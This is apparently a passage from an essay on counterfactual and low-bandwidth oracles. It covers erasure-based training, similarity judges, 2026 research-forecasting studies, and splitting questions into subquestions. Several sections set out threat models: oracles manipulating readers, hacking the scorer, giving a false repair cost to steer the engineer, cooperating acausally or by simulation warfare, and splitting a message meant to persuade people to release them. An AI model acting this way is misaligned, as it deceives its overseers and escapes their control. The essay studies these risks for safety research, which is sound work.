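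"Plagiarize the future" extends the question to any newspaper, magazine, journal, website or blog, and Wei Dai suggested using it to advance any field of research. It suits fields like philosophy best, because a predicted article contains the whole argument and readers can check it. An article about a drug trial would contain only the oracle's guess at the results, so someone would still have to run the trial.

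The third entry, "Superintelligent Agents", proposes asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next. A machine then carries out the recommendation, which may be to ask the oracle another question. For example, the committee might first ask for the consequences of ten possible actions, one at a time. The next question is what the committee would recommend if it knew those ten predictions. If an erasure hides the answer, the real committee reads the ten predictions and decides.

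Wei Dai compared the result to a quantilizer, a proposed agent that picks at random from the best few percent of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one. Taking the best of ten ordinary suggestions has a similar effect. If each of the 11 questions has a separate draw, people have to step in during about one decision in ten.

This entry lacks a safeguard that the other two have, because the machine can act on the answer without anyone reading it first. In a related entry, cousin_it proposes asking for a message from people's future selves and leaving a person to decide what to do.

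### The human in the counterfactual loop

Wei Dai pointed out that his forum entry resembled an older idea of Christiano's, and asked whether its lack of novelty counted against it. Armstrong encouraged him to keep submitting ideas.

Christiano proposed the *human in the counterfactual loop* for autonomous systems that trade assets or run heavy machinery and make decisions too fast for people to review. Whenever such a system needs a person's judgment, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a person. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and bases its decision on that prediction.

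At this rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day consults someone ten times a day. Each consultation can be slow and careful, so Christiano suggests that a whole democracy could take the person's place. He would keep the probability above zero because people need to stay in practice and the system may need examples to learn from. He expects a sophisticated AI to need very few examples, because it could learn about people from other sources. For example, someone who hears a colleague ask for care with some boxes can guess that the colleague would object to dropping them.

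Christiano's system acts on its prediction even when the coin comes up heads, and the person may give feedback much later. By then, the results of that action may have changed the person's mind. Hiding the answer after an erasure avoids this.

### Why not use ordinary supervised learning?

In supervised learning, a model learns to match examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Wei Dai noticed that his entries were starting to look like a way to build supervised learning on top of a system trained to seek reward. He asked whether it would ever make sense to do that instead of using supervised learning directly.

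He gave his answer on 10 September 2019 in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The counterfactual oracle is already supervised learning, except that it never stops learning and erasures determine its training examples.

Christiano explains the benefit in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers often train a model on a fixed set of old examples, which become less relevant as the world changes and may contain coincidences that do not hold elsewhere. Ideally, they would keep training on a random sample of the cases the model is used on, and erasures provide that sample. Christiano expected that most systems would not need this, since developers can usually handle these problems with less effort.

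Erasures help the team that wants reports when it takes on a new subject. An oracle trained only on old reports may make mistakes that are never corrected, whereas erasures will eventually provide examples from the new subject. In his post, Wei Dai warns that an oracle built with the methods of the time might perform very badly while it was still adjusting.

### Measuring how alike two texts are

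The scheme depends heavily on how similarity is measured. When Wei Dai explained the scheme in another discussion, a participant replied that similarity is complicated even in theory and that its definition would matter a lot.

Wei Dai himself worried that the oracle might write something that attacks the model doing the comparison. Machine learning models have blind spots, so a strange string of characters might get a high score without resembling the team's report. He suggested falling back on a simpler measure if the model was not secure.

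A simpler measure can miss the meaning of a text. In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI models predict the abstracts of later research papers, and had experts rank the predictions by how close they were to the real abstracts. ROUGE-L, a measure based on the words two texts share in the same order, agreed only weakly with the experts, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their own measure, LACER, which uses a language model as the judge, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (both between 0.5 and 0.6). The test was small, with ten target papers, and the experts were some of the study's own authors.

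The choice of measure also changes which models score best. ROUGE-L measures how much of a prediction's wording also appears in the real abstract. On it, two small models trained on abstracts score 0.19 and 0.20, while OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5 scores 0.11. GPT-5 is well ahead on LACER. An oracle rewarded by ROUGE-L would therefore learn to match the wording of real abstracts, while one rewarded by LACER would be scored by a judge with the kind of blind spots that worried Wei Dai.

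Even a perfectly secure measure can reward vagueness. Suppose the team has a 40% chance of choosing method A and a 30% chance of choosing each of B and C. The measure rates similarity from 1 to 10. A detailed report on method A scores 10 if the team chooses A and 2 otherwise, for an average of 5.2. A vague report that would fit any of the three scores 6 every time, so the oracle scores better by being vague. If the scorer instead gives one point for a similarity of 8 or more and nothing otherwise, the detailed report earns 0.4 on average and the vague one earns nothing.

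Language models usually learn from a different kind of score, based on the probability they gave to each word of the real text. This scoring rule is strictly proper, so the best policy is to give each possible text its true probability. A report drawn from those probabilities would describe method A in full 40% of the time, and the team could draw several reports. Scoring requires a stored copy of the oracle to run on the team's real report, but no judge of similarity. However, much of the score would still depend on predicting the team's choice of words.

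Similarity is also a poor measure when a small error ruins the work. A proof with one false step may closely resemble the correct proof, so a proof checker is a better scorer for proofs.

Wei Dai's post argued that an oracle could not cheat a secure scorer that only computes a simple distance. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scorer is still a physical machine, and that making it hard to hack means running a system that looks for ways to hurt people. Wei Dai later added a note saying he had changed his mind.

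The discussion was about what kind of model training would produce. One possible model tries to make its text match the team's, while another tries to make the scorer report a match. They behave identically until there is a chance to tamper with the scorer. Even the first might try to change what the team writes. Wei Dai concluded that people need a model that minimises the distance between its text and the team's while acting as if it had no influence over what the team writes, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

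### As good as people, but sooner

Rewarding the oracle for resemblance also limits how good the work can be. If the oracle foresees a mistake in the team's report, its highest-scoring answer includes the mistake, and the oracle gains nothing by adding an idea the team would not have had. The main benefit is getting the work early.

People can raise the limit by promising to do better work after an erasure. If they commit ten of their best researchers for a year, the oracle has to predict what those ten would produce. At an erasure rate of 1%, this takes an average of a tenth of a person-year per question, or about five weeks, but they must be willing to put in the full ten person-years when an erasure happens.

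An oracle that cannot predict the researchers exactly has to approximate them. Wei Dai's post lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave open, because an approximate prediction of a person might describe someone with different, non-human values. The text could look much like the researchers' work and still lead readers towards other goals.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to large language models. Someone might give a model an observation of a researcher starting a project, then ask it to predict an observation of the outcome a year later. To answer well, the model has to work out what the researcher did in between. This needs no erasures or year of waiting, but the model has learned only from past text, and it is unclear whether it can predict text from later dates. Hubinger and colleagues think careful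 use of such predictions is the safest known way to get human-level and "slightly superhuman" abilities from language models.

### Dangers in the text itself

One participant in *Contest* asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of the future forum posts to manipulate people. The oracle would reproduce those posts, because they would be part of the ground truth. Wei Dai suggested replacing the public forum with a more secure one, such as a private forum inside a safety research team. That limits who can post, but the oracle then predicts the ideas of a much smaller group.

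Another commenter thought the entry would be incredibly dangerous if the oracle had any ulterior motive. A long post has far more room for persuasion than an answer chosen from a short list, and its readers would be the people working on AI safety.

In July 2020, members of the Alignment Forum discussed a version of Wei Dai's question meant for a future language model, which they called GPT-N. The suggested prompt was the opening of a post that would explain the most promising ways to audit the thinking of complex machine learning models. One participant gave the prompt to a language model of the time and posted its first attempt. The text opened with a promise of an objective comparison of methods, followed by some recommended introductory reading and the start of a definition of artificial intelligence. The participant stopped there because the next paragraph repeated the previous one.

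The discussion produced several ways in which a more capable model could do harm:

- It might make a compelling case for a false conclusion, for example that safety work is pointless. The person who raised this suggested asking the model for a counterargument too.
- In explaining how an AI could take over the world, it might describe a plan that terrorists could carry out without one.
- It might match human writing everywhere except after prompts from people trying to automate AI safety, and answer those with manipulative text.
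- Researchers might gradually adopt whatever direction the model made easiest to pursue, although its training had rewarded predicting the next word and not having good ideas.

Erasures offer some protection against the third danger. They fall at random on the same prompts people use, so a model that answered those prompts very differently from human authors would lose reward. But a few persuasive sentences in an otherwise accurate post would barely change the score. Erasures don't protect against the fourth danger, which can arise even if every prediction is honest.

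### Predicting papers that people went on to write

Three studies from 2026 test how well AI can predict research. They compare the predictions with papers published later. Those papers' authors had not seen the predictions, so the studies neither needed nor used erasures. The results are evidence about how skilled an oracle could be, but not about whether it would manipulate its readers. None of the studies includes the most capable models of late 2026.

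Ajith and colleagues collected about 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. In the task closest to Wei Dai's question, a model reads the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that a new paper mainly builds on, then writes the new paper's title and abstract. LACER rates the result from 1 to 10, and a paraphrase of the real abstract gets 10.

GPT-5 averaged 5.64, or 5.86 when it could search the earlier literature. Handing in one of the earlier papers scored 4.31, so GPT-5 got less than a quarter of the way from copying an old paper to restating the new one. The two small models trained on abstracts scored about 4, worse than copying.

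Some predictions came much closer. A paper from September 2025 reported that a language model's internal activity contains a direction showing whether a question can be answered from the text provided, and that shifting the activity along it changes how often the model declines to answer. GPT-5, with access only to earlier papers, predicted the central idea and scored 9. But the abstract GPT-5 wrote also claimed causal evidence from experiments it had not run, so a reader could use the prediction as a research plan but not as a finding.

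The task gives the model a large hint by naming the papers that the new work builds on. When Ajith and colleagues gave systems only the authors and the date, and asked which papers the authors would build on, just 6% or 7% of the best systems' top guesses were right. An oracle asked for next month's best posts would have to work out what those posts build on without the hint.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give no such hint in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* Their test, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, or 624 trials in all. In each trial, a system uses the topic's papers up to the cutoff to propose up to five ideas. For each idea, a program finds the ten most similar papers from the next four months or so, and a language model judges whether any of them matches the idea in problem, method and detail.

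The table shows how often at least one of the five ideas matched a later paper. "Summary" means the system first condensed recent papers into a paragraph, and "direct" means it worked from up to 20 recent abstracts. MDF is a forecaster that Li and colleagues trained.

| System | Judge: GPT-4.1-mini | Judge: Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, summary | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1, summary | 75.6% | 82.2% |
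| MDF | 54.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, summary | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48.7% | 49.0% |

Broader ideas matched later papers more often, so Qwen2.5-14B's top score does not mean that it foresaw specific discoveries in 95% of trials. Li and colleagues had a language model rate the ideas' breadth from 0 (narrowest) to 12 (broadest) without showing it any later papers. GPT-4.1's summary-based ideas averaged 3.58 and Qwen2.5-14B's averaged 6.48. Across the models whose ideas were rated, the broadest ideas matched a later paper about 41% of the time and the narrowest about 21%, which fits the earlier example of the vague report. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from breadth.

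Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to write whole proposals. The model gets a research question and up to five earlier papers, both taken from a paper published later. A proposal's Future Alignment Score is its similarity to the later paper it matches best. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. Here too, the research question was a useful hint. Before training, the model scored 62.6 with the question alone, but only 51.3 with the earlier papers alone.

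They also tested how good the proposals were. Graduate students compared 60 of them with proposals reconstructed from published papers, and preferred each kind 25 times, with 10 ties. The three students who judged each pair rarely all agreed. The team then used a coding agent to carry out two of the model's proposals. One was a new way of prompting a language model, and the results are weak evidence that it is an improvement. It solved 50 out of 100 competition maths problems, against 48 for the best existing method they tried, but it scored 88 against 92 on a set of logic problems and used nearly three times as many calls to the model.

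### How much depends on the judge

A counterfactual oracle's reward would come from a judge like the ones in these studies, and changing the judge alters the results considerably. MDF's success rate falls from 54.5% to 29.6% with the second judge, partly because that judge returned no usable judgment in 72 of the 624 trials. Even if MDF had succeeded in all 72, its rate would have been only 41%, though failures on single judgments in other trials may explain some of the remaining gap.

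The same thing happens in the other two studies. On a sample of 1,000 papers, Ajith and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat copying an earlier paper by 1.36 points when GPT-5 was also the judge. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the lead was 0.60 points. Wang, Jiang and colleagues rescored 300 of their proposals with a different judge, and the benefit of training shrank from 4.8 points to 1.5.

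Changing the judge affects models' rankings less than their scores. The two judges in PRESCIENCE put the models in a similar order, and the trained model stayed first with every judge that Wang, Jiang and colleagues tried. Stable rankings are enough for choosing between models, but an oracle is trained on the score itself, so it would learn any preference specific to its judge.

People may not be a more reliable standard. In an earlier version of IdeaForecastBench, eight people judged whether ideas matched papers, and their agreement was 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distinctions can be fine. In one example from Li and colleagues, a system predicted an automated search, using planned tactics, for ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The judge accepted as a match a paper whose program chose among seven known attacks, but rejected one whose program discovered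 its own.

### Predictions built on predictions

Forum members who kept asking for the next three months of posts would soon be building on work that nobody had done. Ajith and colleagues simulated something similar. Their program started from the literature of October 2024 and generated a year of papers, day by day. For each paper, it chose the authors and the earlier work it would build on, then had GPT-5 write the abstract. Each day's papers then joined the literature available to later papers.

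The simulated papers were consistently less varied than the real papers of the same year. They also became less novel as the year went on, compared with everything written up to that point. Most of this decline disappeared when they were compared only with the literature from before the simulation, so the program was increasingly repeating its own research rather than drifting back to older work. The simulated teams and reading lists were more varied than the real ones, so the sameness seems to have come mainly from the writing of the abstracts.

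One likely reason is that real researchers run experiments and sometimes get unexpected results, while the simulation never received new facts. Forum members could reduce the problem by doing some real work between rounds and giving the oracle the results.

The reward may add to the sameness. Wang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only to match future papers will favour mainstream research, and that an original idea nobody publishes will score badly. They recommend combining their score with a reward for novelty or diversity. Wei Dai's argument for the safety of a counterfactual oracle was that readers would see only the kind of thing they would have written themselves. Adding a reward for novelty would weaken that argument, because the highest-scoring answer could be something none of them would have written.

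## Splitting a question into parts that are checked one after another

Another way to handle a large question is to split it into *subquestions*, smaller questions whose answers help to answer the larger one. The simplest procedure is to ask one subquestion, check the answer, and end the episode before asking the next. A participant in *Contest* asked Armstrong whether he was interested in such schemes, and he said yes.

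### Two oracles with five bits each

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which people are confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one low-bandwidth oracle for the first 5 bits and a second for the other 5, so that each picks from a list of 32.

Splitting a question between two oracles is safe if people can check the first answer on its own. For example, a water company has a leak in one of 1,024 pipes, in 32 districts of 32 pipes each. The first oracle names a district. Engineers measure the water going in and out, confirm that the district is losing water, reward the oracle and shut it down. Then they ask the second oracle which of the 32 pipes to dig up. The first oracle already has its reward, so it gains nothing from the second one's answer.

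A lock that has 1,024 possible codes and opens only for a complete code differs from the pipes, because nobody can judge the first half of the code until the second arrives. Both rewards are therefore still undecided when people read the full 10 bits. Even if all 32 answers on the list are safe, some of the 1,024 pairs may not be, so each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message that neither could send alone. If the message persuades people to release the oracles, both can collect far more reward than an honest answer would have earned. They would not need to communicate if each could predict the other's half.

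Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for low-bandwidth oracles break down into small subquestions, each with an answer that people can verify independently before asking the next one. Verification protects people only if each oracle cares only about its own episode. The engineers still read 10 bits in total, and an oracle that wanted reward from later questions could spread a harmful message over several answers that each look safe.

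One contest entry shows how a series of questions can break the rule. The entrant wanted to know what would kill them if they were likely to die within ten years while most of humanity lived on. The oracle would choose among disease, accident, murder and "other", and further questions would narrow down the cause. But the first answer could be checked only after the entrant died, so they would ask every later question before the first reward was determined.

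### Splitting questions for a counterfactual oracle

People may split a question to shorten each episode, or to use one answer when they write the next question. They don't need to split it to make the answer fit, because a counterfactual oracle can write an answer of any length. If an answer is going to be read, its episode ends before anyone sees it, so people can ask the next part immediately, and the first oracle gains nothing from what follows.

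People should still check each answer before using it, because a mistake in one part can spoil the rest. If each of five answers has an independent 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time. sandfort proposed a partial check, in which a second counterfactual oracle predicts the first one's score and people discard the answer if the prediction is too low. Both oracles' answers are hidden in the same erasure, because the first oracle is scored only when its answer is hidden. The check can expose an answer that is little better than a guess, but not a mistake that both oracles make.

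After an erasure, the ban on asking again extends to any later part whose answer could change the outcome.

Wei Dai thought that asking questions in sequence was safer than letting a person consult the oracle while producing the ground truth. In a sequence, an earlier answer can change which question comes next, but he argued that it cannot make any given question easier, as long as each question includes the full history. He then noticed that an oracle that escaped could give the next one a false history. Christiano found it hard to see why the difference mattered.

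Splitting the work can also undo the counterfactual design. One entrant wanted three counterfactual oracles to draft international agreements on goals such as reducing starvation or detecting asteroids. A low-bandwidth oracle would then pick the draft most likely to achieve its goal, and the oracle that wrote it would get a reward. Because the reward would depend on the draft being read and chosen, each oracle would have a reason to make its draft persuasive. The entrant suspected that the scheme used too many oracles to be allowed.

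### A series that stops at the first erasure

sandfort's series of oracles, in which each adds one short piece of advice on building a processor, makes use of how quickly read episodes end. At an erasure rate of 1%, a series of 20 pieces has a 0.99²⁰ = 82% chance of finishing unbroken. With ten options for each piece, the complete advice contains about 66 bits, although no single oracle chose more than 3.3 of them.

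Nobody verifies the pieces along the way, but the oracles have no incentive to assemble a harmful message. An oracle can earn reward only if an erasure hides its piece. The series then stops, so no later oracle can add to the message.

In the other 18% of cases, people build a processor from the advice they have read so far and measure its performance. Under sandfort's conversion rule, a randomly drawn option replaces the hidden piece, and the score counts only if that option matches the oracle's choice. With ten options, the score counts in about one series in 55.

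If the erasure hides the seventh piece, the seventh oracle's score comes from a processor built with seven pieces. Only the last oracle can get a score based on all 20 pieces. So each oracle scores best by naming the piece that would help most if the work stopped there.

Splitting a question this way fails when some changes help only in combination. Suppose the current design has a speed of 100. A larger cache raises it to 105. A new instruction set lowers it to 80 on its own, because existing programs run badly on it, but raises it to 150 with a matching compiler. The first oracle picks the cache. The second also passes over the instruction set, because it still makes the processor slower without the compiler. The series of oracles may never reach the best design.

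People could let one oracle choose two changes at once, but ten options for each change make 100 pairs, and a random draw would match the oracle's pair in only one erasure out of 100. It may be better to promise that after an erasure, human engineers will finish the design before anyone measures it. If they would write the compiler, the new instruction set scores 150, but each erasure takes more work.

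### Replacing a distant outcome with nearer events

People can also split a question by time, asking the oracle about nearer events that bear on a distant outcome. The oracle predicts only those events, and people decide what they imply about the outcome. A proxy, by contrast, stands in for the outcome when the oracle's answer is scored.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative events, which they call indicators. A *conditional tree* starts with the current probability of the distant outcome and shows how it changes as each indicator happens or doesn't. In their made-up example, a person starts with a 10% chance of infection. Learning that the person has had a vaccine halves the chance to 5%, and then learning that the person was exposed multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

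A good indicator should be reasonably likely as well as important. *Value of information* measures both, as the amount of uncertainty that people can expect the indicator to remove:

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the outcome and q is the probability of the indicator. The outcome's probability becomes p₁ if the indicator happens and p₀ if it does not. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

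H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

The table compares two indicators for an outcome that now has a probability of 20%.

| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 50% | 1% |
| Probability of the outcome if it happens | 30% | 90% |
| Probability of the outcome if it does not | 10% | 19.3% |
| Value of information | 0.047 bits | 0.017 bits |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 6.5% | 2.3% |

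Indicator B would be far more alarming, but people will almost certainly learn only that it did not happen, so indicator A is the better question for the oracle. If the oracle puts the chance of A at 80% instead of 50%, people can raise their estimate of the outcome from 20% to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

The oracle gets its score when the deadline for indicator A arrives. The figures of 30% and 10% come from people's judgment. Splitting the question by time leaves them unscored, and nobody can check them until the distant outcome is known.

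### What the forecasting studies found

McCaslin and colleagues chose the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which is very hard to score. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would considerably change their estimates. Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on all 75 and more careful ones on a shortlist.

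The shortlisted questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Those sites do not choose questions for this purpose, so the comparison was not very demanding. The best question across all dates removed only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The best one for 2030 removed 3.6%, mostly because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened.

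In a later survey, seven superforecasters considered combinations of indicators. Their average estimate of the risk was 0.94%. It would rise to 6.21% if two things happened:

- by 2030, a panel of experts concludes that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible to make at fairly low cost
- by 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk.

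The superforecasters gave this combination a 2.82% chance, so it accounts for 2.82% × 6.21% = 0.18 percentage points of the 0.94, or about a fifth. They saw most of the risk in futures where at least one of the two warnings never comes.

These figures record how much people expect to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether they do. In a companion study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find the most informative questions that would be settled by 2030. One side put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They were evidently able to agree on what to watch, though neither side moved much towards the other on the risk.

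*Question clusters* are a looser way of connecting near events to a distant future. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports that the political scientist Philip Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic argue that scenarios are often too broad to be useful and single forecasts too narrow. A cluster gathers several narrow questions around a scenario, and the answers help show what kind of future is coming. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) calls these answers "signposts". For a scenario in which two countries drift into war, the questions might ask whether either will raise tariffs, recall its ambassador or call up reservists within a year.

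Counting the same evidence twice is a mistake. If one quarrel leads to both the tariffs and the recall, the two together provide little more evidence than either alone. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking about all 16 combinations of their four best indicators instead of multiplying separate updates.

Short-range questions can also show when to distrust long-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even at shorter range (*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*).

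### Whether AI can choose the parts

The interviews and surveys took a lot of work, so it would help if AI could find good subquestions. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market. For each question, a model read recent news and proposed one subquestion that would be answered within a 30-day window. The score measured how far the market price moved around the time the answer became known, and a subquestion too vague to settle scored zero.

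The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random. For a market that starts at 50%, these scores are equivalent to moves to about 57% and 55%. More capable models scored higher. The best ones tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are well behind those of late 2026, so the best score is probably higher now.

Models are also poor at identifying which subquestions matter to their own forecasts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models predict the points on which repeated forecasts of the same event would disagree. The predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle did. Comparing many finished forecasts worked better. Before one basketball game, a model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts differed on whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier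 game. Anyone can look that up, so this method can find subquestions that people can check immediately. However, the points on which a model's forecasts disagree may not be the ones that decide the outcome.

Once people have the subquestions, they can hide the main question from whoever answers them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that does this with AI forecasters. One forecaster splits a question into one to five subquestions, and others answer them without seeing the original. Hiding the main question from an oracle would make it harder for the oracle to slant its answers towards a particular conclusion, although a capable oracle might guess what the subquestions were for.

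### Questions that resist both methods

Some questions can be only partly split. To predict the harm from climate change by 2100, McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking for the average global temperature in 2040. That helps with a forecast, but it is less useful for choosing between climate policies, because the 2040 figure will reflect only the policy that governments adopted.

Other questions can hardly be split. A plan for building a safe AI may have a flaw that arises only when all its parts work together. Checking the parts separately would miss it, and there may be no warning before someone carries out the plan.

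## Letting people consult the oracle on subquestions while they answer

In evhub's entry to *Contest*, people split a question into parts only after an erasure. They then consult the oracle on the parts before the main question is scored. The answer they write with this help becomes the ground truth.

Suppose a town asks whether to repair its old bridge or replace it, and an erasure hides the oracle's answer:

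1. An engineer has to answer the question instead. The engineer may ask the oracle three subquestions: what would a repair cost, how long would it last, and what would a new bridge cost?
2. Each subquestion has its own draw. If an erasure hides one of the answers, the engineer works it out in the same way as the main question, again with the oracle's help.
3. The engineer writes an answer to the main question, and a program compares it with the oracle's.

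The oracle answers that a repair would cost $2.4 million and last 15 years, and that a new bridge would cost $10 million and last 60. Four repairs would cover the same 60 years for $9.6 million, so the engineer recommends repair. The oracle scores well if its stored answer is also "repair". If 1% of answers are erased, the engineer has a 97% chance of reading all three subanswers.

evhub wrote the score as a loss, so lower is better:

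L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

Q is the question, M is the oracle and M(Q) is its answer. H(Q|M) is the answer a person gives when they can ask the oracle anything except Q. An automatic system, such as a language model, computes d, the distance between these two answers. The oracle receives this distance as its loss only if an erasure hides M(Q).

Excluding Q stops the engineer from asking for the hidden answer directly, but the formula still allows them to ask the same question in other words. The entry also needs an exception to Armstrong's rule against using several oracles on the same problem.

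### Iterated amplification

evhub called the entry a way to do *iterated amplification*. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed this method for tasks that people can neither do nor judge well, such as designing a transit system. A person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model, and the model learns to match the answers of the whole group.

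At first the model's answers are random, so the person has to work alone, and the model learns to copy their simplest answers. The person can then combine simple answers into slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. If this keeps working, the model eventually approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of that person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name *imitative amplification* for training a model to imitate a person who can consult it. evhub's entry does this with training examples that come from erasures.

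If the engineer can consult the oracle on subquestions, the oracle's answers could become better than anything the engineer could write alone, with very little human work. If every question has three subquestions and the erasure rate is 1%, each answer the engineer writes leads to an average of only 0.03 more. When the main question is erased, the engineer therefore writes about 1.03 answers on average.

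Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can split real questions.

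### Could a subanswer make the main answer easier to predict?

The dispute began with Wei Dai's worry that the oracle might choose its subanswers partly to make the main answer easier to predict.

The bridge example shows how this could happen. The two totals, $9.6 million and $10 million, are so close that the engineer might recommend either option. Suppose each has a 50% chance, and the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. If the oracle falsely puts the cost of a repair at $4 million, four repairs appear to cost $16 million, and the engineer is certain to recommend a new bridge. The oracle can store "replace" as its main answer, knowing that it will later give the false figure. It risks a penalty for that figure only if an erasure hides it. The table gives the expected losses once an erasure has hidden the main answer.

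| Figure the oracle gives for a repair | Loss on the subquestion | Loss on the main question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 million (honest) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $4 million (false) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Christiano replied that the oracle answers each question to do well on that question alone. In the table, only the loss on the subquestion would then affect the figure it gives for a repair, so an honest figure is its best answer. People could just as well put the subquestions to other oracles. If the oracle instead tried to minimize its total loss, he said, any series of questions would cause a problem. evhub agreed that this would be a problem for every counterfactual oracle.

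Wei Dai found the objection reasonable but still thought that nested questions were more dangerous than questions asked in sequence. He gave two reasons.

One was *simulation warfare*, in which an AI simulates another AI many times and rewards the copies that help it. The real AI can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so it may comply. An oracle working on the main question could use this to influence the oracles that answer the subquestions. Christiano answered that an oracle in a sequence could do the same to the oracles before it, to get an easier question. Wei Dai thought this would not happen in a sequence if each oracle cared only about the question it actually received, but that nested questions would still be at risk.

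His other reason concerned an oracle that tries to do well on every question in some fixed set. He argued that manipulation can't make any one question in a sequence easier, but it can make a nested question easier, because the false repair cost changes what the engineer writes about the bridge.

Christiano preferred to ask which models training would select. In ordinary training, developers already have the engineer's answer when they compare candidate models. An earlier version of the model supplied the repair cost, so a new candidate gets no credit for influencing the engineer. Christiano even thought developers could train on all the data instead of only the erased episodes. He accepted that this would produce predictions that come true when people read them, and asked why that would be bad. Armstrong's simulation suggests one reason, since the forecast that came true there also had by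 far the largest errors.

Christiano also considered training that reinforces the random choices a model makes while reasoning. If the loss in a round is lower than expected, training makes the choices in that round more likely. If a round covered the main question and its subquestions together, this would reinforce whatever reasoning produced the $4 million figure. Wei Dai's worry therefore depends on whether training reinforces a subanswer for its effect on the main answer.

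### Rewarding the oracle only if every answer is hidden

evhub's first response to Wei Dai was to reward the oracle only when erasures hide the answers to all the subquestions as well. Nobody then reads anything from the oracle before the scoring, so it can't influence the main answer.

Such rewards would be extremely rare. With five questions and a 1% erasure rate, the chance that all five answers are hidden is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. People would also have to answer every question themselves. The table shows how quickly both problems grow if each question has three subquestions.

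| Levels below the main question | Answers people must write | Chance that erasures hide all the oracle's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 10⁸ |
| 2 | 13 | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 40 | 1 in 10⁸⁰ |
| 4 | 121 | 1 in 10²⁴² |

evhub accepted that no oracle could learn from such rare rewards. He was assuming that developers could specify the model's goal directly, without training data, so that the rarity of the reward wouldn't matter.

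Wei Dai pointed out that the time and money needed to answer the questions matter even then, because the oracle has to predict what people would write after working through the whole tree of questions. If they would run out of either first, the oracle can only predict an unfinished answer.

For developers who do need training data, evhub suggested approximating the rule by either making erasures more likely for subquestions or making the reward grow exponentially with the depth of the erasures. Either way, most of the expected reward should come from cases where all the answers are hidden.

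Both ideas have serious drawbacks. For the bridge, an 80% erasure rate on the three subquestions would hide all of them about half the time, but the engineer would write an average of 3.4 answers instead of 1.03. For the tree of 121 answers, hiding every subquestion about half the time would require an erasure rate of about 99.4%, so people would write nearly all the answers by hand. If the rate stays at 1%, the reward when all three bridge subquestions are erased would have to be about a million times the ordinary reward. Wei Dai asked whether these ideas still had any value if the rule they approximate makes no sense, and evhub conceded the point.

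### A loss that sums to zero

evhub then returned to the original loss, on the condition that each run of the oracle cares only about its own reward. He still saw a danger that the runs would "acausally cooperate". Copies of the same model can coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can work out that the others will reason as it does. The copy that estimates the repair cost might give the false figure because it expects other copies to return the favour.

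To remove the benefit of cooperating, evhub proposed subtracting the average loss on the other questions:

L(Q) = d(H(Q|M′), M(Q)) − (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ d(H(Q′|M′), M′(Q′))

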